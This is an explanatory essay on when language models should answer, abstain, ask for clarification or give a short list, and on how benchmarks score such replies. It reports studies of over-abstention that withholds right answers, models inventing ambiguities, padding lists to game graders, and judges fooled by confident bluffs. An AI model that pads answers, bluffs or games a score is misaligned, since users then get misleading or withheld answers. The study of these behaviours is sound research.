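### What abstaining gains and loses

*Selective answering* means answering some questions and abstaining on the rest. A system that does this can be described by the share of questions it answers and the error rate among those answers. (Papers on abstention call this share "coverage", which is different from the coverage of an answer set.) To plot the error rate against the share answered, the developer ranks the questions by confidence and calculates the error rate at each possible cutoff.

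Suppose that a model's top answer is 95% likely to be right on 50 of 100 questions, 70% likely on 30, and 42% likely on 20 near-ties. If it answers only the first 50, 5% of its answers will be wrong. The error rate rises to 14.4% if it answers the first 80 and to 23.1% if it answers them all. If its confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, the error rate would stay at 23.1% however many questions it answered, and abstaining would lose answers without making the rest more reliable.

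Near-ties are the first questions that such a system declines to answer, although the model often knows a good deal about them. Identifying one year in a century takes about 6.6 yes-or-no questions, and choosing between two years takes one. A model that has narrowed the date to 1931 or 1932 therefore has about 85% of the information needed to identify the year, and "I don't know" gives the reader none of it. If the system in the example named two candidates on each of its 20 near-ties, with an 82% chance that one of the two was right, about 15% of all its replies would leave out the right answer, and every question would get an answer.

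"I don't know" is the better reply when the samples are spread over fifty unrelated names, or when naming any candidate is likely to do harm, as with guessing what an unlabeled pill is.

### Does confidence drive abstention?

A developer could leave the decision to the model, but this works only if the model abstains when its confidence is low. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether models do this, using 1,000 four-option factual questions. They first made the models choose an option and recorded the probability of each choice, then asked the same questions with abstaining as a fifth option.

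GPT-4o was more likely to abstain when its earlier confidence was low, and confidence predicted abstention far better than the difficulty or wording of the question. At a confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain. The change was gradual, with 10 points more confidence making abstention about 12 points less likely.

But the abstentions were not well chosen. GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer. When it could abstain, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and abstained on 56.6%. If its answers didn't otherwise change, abstaining lost about 34 right answers per 100 questions and avoided 23 wrong ones. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only to 69.1%. A simple cutoff on the recorded probabilities would probably have done better, because in a separate set of questions, right answers had higher probabilities than wrong ones about 90%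 of the time. The prompt also encouraged caution by warning that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one.

To test whether confidence causes abstention, Kumaran and colleagues changed the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They took the average difference in activity between 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted it while the model responded to 500 others. The model abstained on 66.5% of them with the strongest push toward low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push toward high confidence. This is good evidence that something inside the model controls abstention, but weaker evidence that it is confidence in the answer. The researchers chose the 50 questions by comparing the probability of the best answer with the probability of abstaining, so the push may have acted partly on the tendency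 to abstain itself.

They also told the models what confidence to require, as a developer might for the mason, and the models adjusted, but not precisely. When GPT-4o was 80% confident and the instruction was to answer above 46%, it still abstained about half the time. With the same prompt, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the required confidence reached 80%, and the researchers had to reword the instruction. These are older models, but the result is a reason to apply a 90% rule in the surrounding software rather than in the prompt.

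### Announcing a reward for "I don't know"

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tried a more elaborate prompt. It tells the model that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0.4. It also asks the model to state its confidence and lists five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. The points appear only in the prompt, with no training. Whenever a model abstained, the researchers made it guess, which showed how many right answers it had withheld.

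The table gives results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, the set of mostly obscure facts. The third method makes the model guess on every question, then keeps only its most confident answers, as many as the model gave with the full prompt.

| Method | Questions answered | Answers that were wrong | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 97.0% | 53.3% | 0.6% |
| Told to say "I don't know" when uncertain | 29.0% | 22.0% | 53.2% |
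| Keep the most confident answers | 56.4% | 32.3% | 17.8% |
| Full prompt with rewards | 56.4% | 35.5% | 19.2% |

Simply permitting "I don't know" produced the lowest error rate but lost more than half of the right answers. With the same permission, Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, answered only 0.2% of the questions, too few to be useful.

The full prompt did slightly worse than ranking answers by stated confidence for GPT-5 mini, slightly better for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and much better for Llama, where 51.5% of answers were wrong with the full prompt and 57.1% with ranking. Without the announced rewards, GPT-5 mini answered 76% of the questions and got 43% of those wrong. Without the request for a confidence figure, it answered only 25%.

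The models didn't respond to the rewards optimally. Under this scheme, answering is worthwhile only if p, the chance of being right, is above 70%, since p − (1 − p) must exceed 0.4. A model that estimated its chances accurately and followed this rule would be right on more than 70% of the questions it answered, but GPT-5 mini was right on only 64.5%. Zong and colleagues also found that behavior depended far more on the reward for abstaining than on the penalty for a wrong answer. Telling a model that an error on the plaque is ten times as bad as a delay may therefore change its behavior very little.

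### Training the model or training a checker

Training might produce better abstentions than prompting. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways to train for abstention, using Qwen3-14B. One used reinforcement learning to teach the model when to reply "IDK". The other left the model unchanged and trained a separate checker on 8,000 of its answers, labeled right or wrong, to estimate how likely each new answer was to be right. The system showed an answer only if the estimate exceeded a threshold of 65% in one test and 85% in another.

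The baseline filtered answers using the original model's own judgment of them, adjusted on questions with known answers. The table shows the average of the two tests on 2,000 TriviaQA questions.

| System | Questions answered | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Filter using the model's own judgment | 20.2% | 23.0% |
| Best version with reinforcement learning | 27.6% | 22.1% |
| Trained checker | 30.9% | 14.5% |

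Most of the checker's gain in questions answered came at the 85% requirement, where the filter let through only two of the 2,000 answers. At that level, the checker answered 20.9% of the questions and got 11.3% of those wrong, below the 15% that the requirement allows.

The changes to reinforcement learning gave inconsistent results across three repeats. This may be partly because the training compares several attempts at the same question. If the model answers in every attempt, a higher penalty for errors lowers all the scores equally, so the comparison does not train it to abstain. The three checker runs took less than two hours of training in total, compared with nearly 24 for the twelve reinforcement learning runs.

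The checker did not transfer well. On 500 questions from real Google searches, with 85% confidence required, 33.8% of its answers were wrong. Under a score that penalized errors, it did worse than a system that never answered. Automatic grading explains some of this. A human review found that the grader had rejected many valid answers, but the checker's score was still slightly negative after those corrections. A developer should therefore fit and test a checker on the questions that users ask.

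The checker also scores only one answer at a time. If it correctly gave 1931 a 42% chance, the system would reply "IDK" under either requirement. The developer could instead have the checker score 1931 and 1932 separately, and have the system name both when neither score meets the requirement but their sum does.

### When to ask what the user meant

Asking the mason "Do you mean 1931 or 1932?" won't resolve the tie, because the year is what he wants to find out. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) gives four conditions for a useful clarifying question: a direct answer would have been wrong, the user can answer the question, the model can't find the right answer without the user's reply, and the model knows the answer once the meaning is clear.

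The last condition often fails. Baan and colleagues took ambiguous questions from real Google searches and gave models a clarified version of each from the start. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy rose from 59.1% to 68.7%, but the smaller Qwen3-8B's rose only from 33.1% to 33.7%, so asking its users what they meant would mostly waste their time.

Without special instructions, the six models in the study asked a question or abstained only 3% of the time. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) found the same pattern in ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In most tests, these models answered directly more than 95% of the time. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most of them recognized 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. Su and Cardie conclude that models notice ambiguity but don't show it. That seems only partly right, because the models also called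 many clear questions ambiguous, and labeling questions ambiguous too often would raise their recognition rate even if they couldn't tell the two kinds apart.

Baan and colleagues tried to improve these decisions by showing each model ten of its own sampled answers and letting it choose whether to answer, ask or abstain. Accuracy rose for all six models, though for some, much of the gain came from abstaining on questions they would have got wrong. The models still weren't good at deciding when to ask. Between 55% and 64% of the questions they chose to clarify were ambiguous, compared with 52% to 55% of those they answered directly. Sometimes they attributed their own errors to an ambiguity that didn't exist. When a model's samples named different actors for one role, for example, it might respond as if there were several versions of the film. In the bridge example, a model making this mistake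 would ask "Do you mean the first opening or the second?" when there was only one.

*What Is a Clarification?* (2026) suggests a way to catch some of these inventions. The model writes a more specific question for each of its answers, then answers that question afresh. If it reliably answers "When did cars first cross the bridge?" with 1932, it has some grounds for treating this as a separate reading. The check isn't conclusive, because a model can be consistent about something that never happened.

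Even when a question has a real ambiguity, answering each reading may be better than asking which one the user meant. "Trains first crossed in 1931 and cars in 1932" is as short as a question and saves the user a turn. Asking makes more sense when the answers are long or there are many readings. OpenAI's example is a request for the roster of "the giants", which could mean a baseball team in San Francisco, a football team in New York or a baseball team in Japan. The assistant should ask which one, unless it knows that the user follows San Francisco.

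In another example, a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester. OpenAI wants the assistant to assume Rochester, New York, say so, and invite a correction, and it counts asking "New York or Minnesota?" as a violation. Stating an assumption is better when one reading is much more likely and the user can correct a wrong guess with one more message. If correcting the assistant takes about as much effort as answering its question, stating an assumption saves users effort on average, because many won't have to correct it. Asking first is better when the result of a wrong guess would be hard to undo, such as a message sent to the wrong person.

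### When only one answer fits

If a user insists on one year, the reply can give one as long as it also mentions the other: "If I have to pick, 1931, but it's close to a coin toss with 1932."

Software that accepts only one year is less flexible, and a clarifying question doesn't help when nobody is there to answer it. The best solution is for the developer to add fields for alternatives and for whether the date has been checked, so that the record holds 1931 as the year, 1932 as an alternative and "unverified" as the status. Some formats already have room for a note. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer asks for JavaScript code and nothing else. The approved reply states its assumption about where the code will run in a comment at the top, instead of asking.

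If there is only one field, the software should leave it blank whenever the answer is less certain than the task requires. If the field can't be blank, the developer has to choose a rule for breaking ties and log them separately. Always taking the most likely year, or the earlier one in an exact tie, keeps two records of the same bridge from disagreeing. But taking the earlier year in thousands of exact ties would make bridges look older, on average, than they are. Choosing at random avoids that bias, and storing the choice lets later records reuse it.

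### The burden on users

Disclosing uncertainty takes up the user's time. OpenAI warns that trivial questions "may waste the user's time and cognitive resources", and so may long lists and frequent refusals. People did poorly with lists of about 51 labels in Zhang and colleagues' image-labeling experiment, and the search engine in Kim and colleagues' study became less appealing when it said "I'm not sure". A user who keeps getting "I don't know" may switch to a system that guesses confidently.

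This is a good argument against ten-item lists and against asking about every possible ambiguity. It is much weaker against naming a second year in a near-tie. When reading "or 1932" takes one second and correcting a wrong date takes ten minutes, the extra words are worthwhile if they prevent one such error in 600 replies. A system that adds them only in near-ties will leave most of its answers unchanged.

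Frequent refusals are harder to defend. When simply permitted to say "I don't know", GPT-5 mini withheld more than half of its right answers, so the gain in reliability would have left many users without answers they needed. The remedy is to abstain more selectively and to offer a shortlist when the model has one. The abstention experiments measured errors and the share of questions answered, but not whether people kept using the system, so a developer also needs to track how often users rephrase a question or give up after a refusal.

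## Scoring lists and abstentions

Most tests of language models count the share of questions that a model gets right, so a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. If a model splits its probability between 1931 and 1932, answering "1931" scores 0.42 points on average, compared with 0 for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that abstaining is never the best reply on a test that scores every reply 0 or 1 and always gives abstentions 0. Letting the model search doesn't change this, because a guess still has a better expected score than abstaining whenever the search finds nothing.

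Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

*SimpleQA Verified* (2025) shows how much this can hide. Haas, Yona and colleagues selected the benchmark's 1,000 short factual questions from OpenAI's SimpleQA and corrected them. The last column is the right answers minus the wrong ones.

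| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | F-score | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 43.6% | 1.1% | 55.6 | 11.7 |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 62.6% | 3.0% | 34.9 | −28.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% | 28.3 | 2.9 |

By accuracy, GPT-4o looks much better than Claude Opus 4, but it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers.

The F-score, SimpleQA's main measure, is meant to balance accuracy against caution. It is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. With C right answers, A attempts and N questions, it equals 2C / (N + A). One more attempt raises the score if its chance of being right is above half the current score, or C / (N + A). For Gemini 2.5 Pro, any guess with more than a 28% chance of being right raises the score, and even a model with a nearly perfect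 score would gain from guesses just above 50%. The F-score therefore still rewards an unqualified "1931" from every model in the table.

### A stated confidence threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a sentence to each question that tells the model how confident it must be to answer. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the *confidence threshold*. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

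p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying this by 1 − t gives p − t, so answering beats abstaining exactly when p is above t. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. (The 2025 paper gives 2 points for 0.75, which doesn't fit its own formula.)

Taking points off for wrong answers is an old rule, used in several Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. *Credal Classification based on AODE and compression coefficients* (Corani and Antonucci, 2012) describes the same rule for programs that sort items into classes. The rule also applies to the mason's choice between engraving and waiting.

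Kalai and colleagues add that the test should announce the threshold, and that mainstream benchmarks should adopt this practice. If the penalty is secret, cautious models do better when it is high and bold models do better when it is low. If the penalty is in the prompt, one model can do best at every threshold by adjusting when it abstains. They call this *behavioral calibration*, and an evaluator can check it by asking the same questions at several thresholds. The bridge model should answer "1931" at t = 0.3 and "I don't know" at t = 0.5. Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but announcing it is at least fair to every model. The experiments on abstention found that, in practice, models adjust only loosely to announced rewards.

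At t = 0.5, "1931" has an expected score of 0.42 − 0.58 = −0.16, so the model should say "I don't know", even though it could name a pair of years with an 82% chance of containing the right one. Kalai and colleagues concede that the categories right, wrong and "I don't know" are incomplete. They published their argument in *Nature* in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). According to *Reproducing the experiments*, the guide to the paper's code, they asked four leading models all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with different instructions about abstaining. They graded the answers with SimpleQA's own prompt, which gives no partial credit for a list.

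Counting the pair as a full right answer would give it a score of 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64 at t = 0.5. But then a list of all four years, or of every year in the century, would score 1, so the rule must penalize longer lists.

### Partial credit for a list

Researchers who study classifiers, programs that assign an item to one of a fixed set of classes, have worked on this problem for years. Mortier, Wydmuch and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Set-Valued Prediction in Multi-Class Classification*, describe the usual form of a *set utility*. A list of m answers earns g(m) if it contains the truth and 0 if it doesn't, and g falls as m grows. The expected score is

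g(m) × P

where P is the probability that the truth is on the list.

The simplest choice is g(m) = 1/m, which researchers call discounted accuracy. Under this rule, "1931" scores 0.42 and "1931 or 1932" scores 0.82/2 = 0.41. A list can never score higher than the best single answer, because its score is the average probability of its members and an average can't exceed the largest value. When all the candidates are equally probable, the scores are equal. Mortier and colleagues give an example with ten classes at 10% each, where naming all ten and naming any one both score 0.1.

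Corani and Antonucci retell Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá's argument against discounted accuracy. Two doctors must say whether each patient is healthy or diseased. Doctor Random tosses a coin, and Doctor Vacuous always answers "healthy or diseased". The hospital earns money in proportion to discounted accuracy, and both doctors average one half per patient. But Doctor Vacuous brings in one half every time, while Doctor Random brings in 1 or 0. A manager who dislikes risk should therefore prefer Doctor Vacuous, so a two-option answer that includes the truth should earn more than half credit.

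This is a fairly weak argument about the hospital's income. Over 10,000 visits, Doctor Random's average would typically differ from one half by only half a percentage point, which the manager would hardly notice. The patients have a better reason to prefer Doctor Vacuous. He tells them nothing, but they know they still need a diagnosis, while Doctor Random's patients may start a treatment because of a coin toss. The same reason supports extra credit for "1931 or 1932", since a reader who sees two years knows she has to check.

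Two common utilities set the credit for a correct pair at 0.65 and 0.80. Each is a quadratic in x = 1/m:

u65 = 1.6x − 0.6x²

u80 = 2.2x − 1.2x²

A footnote in Corani and Antonucci's paper swaps the formulas for u65 and u80. The F-measure, which comes from search engine research, gives 2/(1 + m) to a list of m answers that includes the right one. This score always falls between u65 and u80 for lists of two or more. Mortier and colleagues also propose a gentler rule for cases where long lists do little harm. One version deducts the same amount for each extra answer, so naming all 100 years of a century would still earn half a point.

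The table gives the expected score of the best list of each length for the bridge.

| Rule | Credit for a correct pair | One year | Two years | Three years | Four years | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted accuracy | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 1931 |
| u65 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 1931 or 1932 |
| F-measure | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 1931 or 1932 |
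| u80 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 1931 or 1932 |
| Equal steps over a century | 0.995 | 0.42 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.98 | All four years |
| Full credit at any length | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 1.00 | All four years |

The equal-steps rule suits the historian searching the archive.

### When a pair beats one answer

If two answers are exactly tied at probability p, naming one scores p and naming both scores 2p × g(2). The pair is better whenever

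g(2) > 1/2

This holds for any p, however much probability lies elsewhere. For a tie among m answers, the full list beats a single answer when g(m) is above 1/m. Mortier and colleagues prove more generally that, for any set of probabilities, a list of m answers can't be the best reply if its credit is below 1/m.

In a near-tie, the pair has a higher expected score than the single likeliest answer if g(2) is above p₁/(p₁ + p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the two largest probabilities. For the bridge this is 0.42/0.82, so "1931 or 1932" is the better reply as long as a correct pair earns more than 51.2% of full credit.

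Generous credit also rewards listing two answers when one is much more likely than the other. Under u65, a pair has a higher expected score than the leading answer alone if the leader is less than 1.86 times as likely as the runner-up. Under u80, the threshold is 4 times. A model with 75% on 1931 and 20% on 1932 would score slightly better under u80 with "1931 or 1932" (0.76) than with "1931" (0.75), but a reader would think the two years were equally likely. For ordinary factual questions, u65 seems the safer choice.

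The choice can also change which system looks best. *Credal Model Averaging for classification* (Corani and Mignatti, 2014) compared three methods of predicting where Alpine marmots dig their burrows. Each method answered "present or absent" when its prediction depended too much on its starting assumptions. The method that gave this double answer least often scored highest under u65, while the one that gave it most often scored highest under u80 once the training set had more than about 60 locations.

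### Finding the best list

A century's 100 years can form about 10³⁰ different lists, but Mortier and colleagues show that only 100 of them need checking, one for each length. Lists of the same length earn the same credit if they are right, so the best list of each length contains the most likely answers. The search takes three steps.

1. Sort the answers from most to least likely.
2. Compute g(1) times the first probability, g(2) times the sum of the first two, and so on.
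3. Choose the length with the highest value.

For most of the usual rules, the program can stop the first time the value falls. Under u65 the bridge values are 0.42, 0.53 and 0.43, so it stops after the third. This shortcut works if each one-step increase in list length raises 1/g(m) by at least as much as the previous one did, which is true for u65, u80 and the F-measure. *Compact set-valued deep ensembling in multi-class classification* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) extends the search to rules that penalize some errors less than others. In its example, a drone misidentifies a plant disease but still calls in the right expert.

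The result is the best possible list only if the probabilities are right.

### Padding

If a scoring rule gives too much credit for long lists, a model can raise its score by adding answers it doesn't believe. The grading prompt in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) seems open to this, because it marks a reply correct if it "matches, implies or covers the correct answer". A reply that lists ten years could reasonably pass if one of them is correct.

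Set utilities penalize extra answers. Under u65, adding a third answer cuts the credit for a list that contains the correct one from 0.65 to 0.47. For the bridge, adding a third year would raise the expected score only if that year had a probability above 32%, and 1934 has 10%.

The same utilities fail badly on questions with few options. Under u80, "yes or no" scores 0.80 on every yes-or-no question, so a model that is 79% sure of "yes" scores better on average by naming both. Doctor Vacuous would get 80% on the whole test without examining anyone. "Yes or no" tells the reader no more than "I don't know", so a fair test should score them the same. With four options, naming all of them scores 0.36 under u65, while picking one at random scores 0.25 on average.

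A model can also pad its answer without giving a list. "The early 1930s" is a single phrase but covers five years, so an evaluator who counts phrases would give it full credit. To score it properly, the evaluator has to measure how specific the answer is.

### Lists and abstentions on one scale

Combining u65 with the penalty for wrong answers is not enough. At t = 0.5, "1931 or 1932" would score 0.53 − 0.18 = 0.35, but all four years would score 0.36, because a list that can't be wrong never incurs the penalty. Abstaining would also never be the best reply, since a list of every conceivable year would always score a little above 0.

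A simple fix is to reduce the credit to zero as lists get longer. Suppose a correct reply earns 1 point if it gives one answer, 0.75 for two, 0.5 for three, 0.25 for four and nothing for five or more. A wrong reply loses t/(1 − t), "I don't know" earns 0, and a list of every available option counts as "I don't know". At t = 0.5, the bridge replies score as follows.

| Reply | Expected score |
|---|---|
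| 1931 | −0.16 |
| 1931 or 1932 | 0.44 |
| 1931, 1932 or 1934 | 0.38 |
| All four years | 0.25 |
| "I don't know" | 0 |

A model that put 97% on 1931 would do best by naming only that year, and one that spread its samples evenly over 20 years would have no reason to name any. At t = 0.9, the pair would score about −1. The model should then name all four years, unless the chance of some other year is above about 3%, in which case it should abstain. The steps of 0.25 are only an example, but anyone using a rule of this kind should announce the credits along with the threshold.

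### How much imprecision a user accepts

The credit for a pair should depend on how useful a pair is to the person asking. Lopes de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten (2026), in *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?*, propose a way to find out. They use a family of utilities with one parameter, θ, which includes u65 (θ = 1.6) and u80 (θ = 2.2):

g(m) = (θ + (1 − θ)/m) / m

A correct pair earns (θ + 1)/4, which is half credit at θ = 1 and full credit at θ = 3.

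The procedure narrows this range by about half in each round. It shows the user a few examples with the replies of two classifiers, one of which more often names several answers. It chooses the examples so that a user whose θ is in the middle of the range would find the classifiers equally good. At θ = 2, for instance, a classifier that gives a single right answer 80% of the time ties with one that gives a single right answer 65% of the time and a correct pair 20% of the time (0.65 + 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.80). If the user prefers the second classifier, θ must be above 2.

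In tests on six datasets with a target of θ = 1.4, each round needed between 4 and 12 examples, and the first five rounds needed 32 to 42 in total. But these tests simulated a user with perfectly consistent preferences. A real person might choose wrongly in an early round, and the procedure would then permanently discard the half of the range that contains her true value. Trials with people are the obvious next step, as Lopes de Souza and colleagues say.

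For the bridge, the user's exact preference hardly matters, because "1931 or 1932" is the best list for every θ from about 1.05 up to 3. The preference matters more when one year is moderately favored. If 1931 has a probability of 60% and 1932 has 35%, the pair beats the single year only if θ is above about 1.5.

Lopes de Souza and colleagues also describe preferences that depend on more than a list's length. If the right answer is "car", a user might prefer a list of three vehicles to "car or animal", because the longer list makes more sense as a group. She might also prefer a wrong list to a wrong single answer, because the list showed that the system was unsure. Set utilities don't capture this second preference. If the bridge opened in 1958, "1931" and "1931 or 1932" both score 0.

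### Scoring stated probabilities

An evaluator can avoid choosing a credit for lists by asking the model for probabilities. A *proper scoring rule* is one under which a model gets its best expected score by stating the probabilities it holds. The Brier score, which also appears in some training rewards, adds up the squared errors:

penalty = Σ (qᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here qᵢ is the stated probability of answer i, and yᵢ is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. As with those rewards, the model does best on average when every stated probability equals the true one. The table gives expected penalties for the bridge (lower is better).

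| Stated probabilities | Expected penalty |
|---|---|
| 1931 42%, 1932 40%, 1934 10%, 1958 8% | 0.65 |
| 1931 50%, 1932 50% | 0.68 |
| 25% for each of the four years | 0.75 |
| 1% for every year of a century | 0.99 |
| 1931 100% | 1.16 |

Expressing complete ignorance scores better than answering "1931" without qualification, and an even split between the two leading years scores almost as well as the full distribution. Padding the answer with unlikely years doesn't help, because moving probability to them raises the penalty.

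The sum has to include every answer. Corani and Antonucci use a shorter version that squares only the error on the right answer, but this version is not proper when there are more than two possible answers. For the bridge, it would give honest probabilities an expected penalty of 0.43, while stating 51% for 1931, 49% for 1932 and 0% for the other years would reduce the penalty to 0.38. A model that optimized this score would learn to omit 1934 and 1958.

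Unlike a set utility, a proper score accounts for which listed year is more likely. But it tests the numbers a model gives on request, and a model could give good numbers in a test while answering ordinary users with only "1931". A list score can grade the reply that people read. It seems best to use the proper score to check what the model can report and the list score to check what it includes in its replies.

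### How current benchmarks grade two candidates

Tao and colleagues reproduce parts of a SimpleQA grading prompt, the instructions a second model uses to mark each reply. A reply may hedge or guess as long as it fully includes the right answer and contains no incorrect information. The quoted rules leave it unclear how to mark "1931 or 1932", which includes the right year, because a strict grader could treat the other year as incorrect information.

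SimpleQA Verified has an explicit rule for replies that name several candidates. Haas and colleagues ran the original grader ten times on the same replies and read those whose grades varied most. Soft refusals and hedges were among the recurring problems. Under their revised grading prompt, a reply may mention several candidates if it finally commits to one, and it is graded on that one. A reply that names several without committing counts as "not attempted". The stated aim is to stop models from raising their scores by listing possible guesses.

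The revised rule prevents padding, but it treats "1931 or 1932" the same as "I don't know". "Probably 1931, possibly 1932" counts as right if the bridge opened in 1931 and wrong if it opened in 1932. "I think it was 1931" gets the same grade as "1931". Since the main measure is still the F-score, a developer who wants a better result has a reason to train the model to answer only "1931".

AA-Omniscience comes closer to the threshold rule. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, wrote it for the testing company Artificial Analysis. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. Its main index is

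100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

so a wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns, which corresponds to t = 0.5. The prompt tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but it doesn't state the penalty.

One example in its grading prompt resembles a near-tie. The question is who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy, and the right answer is Carl Ginet. The reply says the model doesn't know, but it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The prompt classifies this as "not attempted", so the reply gets no credit for narrowing the field to two people. The grade depends on the admission of ignorance, and the prompt has no rule for a reply of only "Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet".

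When the benchmark came out, the best model scored 4.8, and a model that refused every question would have come fourth out of 36. Scores are now much higher. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists GPT-6 Astra first with 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 second with 43. Fable 5.1 also has the highest accuracy, at 67%. If the index is still right answers minus wrong ones, Fable 5.1 answered about 24% of the questions wrong and declined or partially answered only about 9%, so it still gives a wrong answer to most of the questions it doesn't get right.

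Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't get right. MiniCPM5-1B has the lowest rate, 1%, but it has only about a billion parameters and probably achieves this by declining almost every question. The rate has the opposite weakness to accuracy, because a model that never answers scores a perfect 0%.

### Hedges and model judges

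Graders that ignore hedges discard some information about whether an answer is correct. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. But the signal is weak. Three-quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge, and sorting answers by how confident they sounded separated right from wrong only slightly better than chance. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* prompts its grader to ignore linguistic cues, which is reasonable if a separate score measures how confident the wording sounds. Without that score, a model has no incentive to hedge the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

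Many evaluations of longer replies use a language model to score them on a scale instead of checking them against a right answer. If the judge gives confident replies higher scores, it could discourage honest lists even where no rule does. WildBench, the only one of the ten benchmarks that doesn't grade answers as simply right or wrong, scores them from 1 to 10. Kalai and colleagues infer from its written instructions that "I don't know" may score lower than a "fair" reply containing a false claim. They also warn that model graders sometimes accept a wrong answer because it is a convincing bluff.

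This interpretation is based on the instructions alone, without measuring what the judge does. GPT-5.6 Sol's mixed verdict on broadened replies doesn't show how a judge treats a second candidate either. An easy, direct test would be to give a judge pairs of replies that differ only in the words "or 1932", on questions where the samples are nearly tied, and count how often the shorter reply wins.

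## Scoring answers that are correct but less specific

Suppose the bridge opened in 1931 and a model answers "the early 1930s". A grader whose answer key contains only "1931" could mark this wrong, partly right or right. Existing tests differ, and each choice encourages a different habit in models that developers tune to score well.

*Composition Collapse* (2026), a study of whether models can combine facts they know, marks an answer incorrect if it gives only the year when the question requires a month and year. Under a rule like that, a model scores best by guessing an exact date. AA-Omniscience has a separate grade for accurate answers at the wrong level of detail, such as "25" when the key says 24.8. But this grade adds nothing to the index that Jackson and colleagues define, so a broad answer scores no higher than "I don't know". *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot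 Interfaces* (2026) uses the same grades as AA-Omniscience. Jiang and colleagues gave broad claims full credit, and a model tuned on that rule would score well by answering "the twentieth century".

It is hard to predict how borderline answers will be scored. Jackson and colleagues prompt the grader to mark "1.5" incorrect when the correct answer is software version "1.5.0". In SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues treat "more than 50k" as not attempted when the correct answer is 120k, because it neither confirms nor contradicts that number.

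### Answer keys with several levels

One solution is to add the broader answers to the answer key. In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) call this approach GRANOLA, short for "granularity of labels". They built such a key for EntityQuestions, an existing set of questions about people, places and works.

1. Take a question and its answer, such as "Where was Fiona Lewis born?" and "Westcliff-on-Sea".
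2. Look up a short description of each in Wikidata.
3. Have a language model, PaLM 2-L, write a series of broader answers and stop before they become trivial. For Lewis, it added "Essex" and "England".
4. Remove entries with mismatched descriptions and answers that are missing, repeated or trivial.

The resulting dataset has 12,452 questions with an average of 2.9 answers each. In a manual check of 124 questions, every answer was factually correct. But 6% of the examples contained a trivial answer, such as "a music label" for a question about which label represents a singer, and 9% had levels in the wrong order or a level that was no broader than the one before it.

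A reply is accurate if it matches an answer at any level. Its informativeness depends on the most specific level it matches:

informativeness = exp(−λ(i − 1))

where i is the level, counting from 1 for the most specific, and λ sets how fast the credit falls. A wrong answer or "I don't know" has an informativeness of 0.

### How much standard scoring misses

With ordinary decoding, PaLM 2-L matched the original answer key on 49.5% of questions and matched only a broader answer on another 5.6%. The second figure is small because the model rarely gave broad answers. In different samples, ChatGPT said the economist Mark Bils was born on 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958, all wrong dates in the right year.

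Yona and colleagues therefore tried DRAG (decoding with response aggregation), which samples several replies and has a language model write the most specific answer consistent with all of them. For Bils, that answer is "1958". DRAG's accuracy was nearly 20 points higher on the GRANOLA key than on the original key. For the smaller PaLM 2-M, errors fell from 50% to about 36%, and correct broad answers rose from 5% to 20%. Telling the model to say "I don't know" cut errors by about as much, but the model then abstained on 20% of questions, compared with 7% with DRAG.

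As subjects became more obscure, accuracy fell steeply on the original answer key but leveled off on the GRANOLA key. Yona and colleagues conclude that models store coarse information about rare subjects. This is probably partly true, but they concede that broad answers are easier to guess. A model could answer "Russia" from a Russian-sounding name without having stored any information about the person.

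DRAG is also sensitive to outlier samples. If it draws ten replies about the bridge, there is a 57% chance that at least one is 1958, in which case an answer consistent with all ten must cover nearly three decades.

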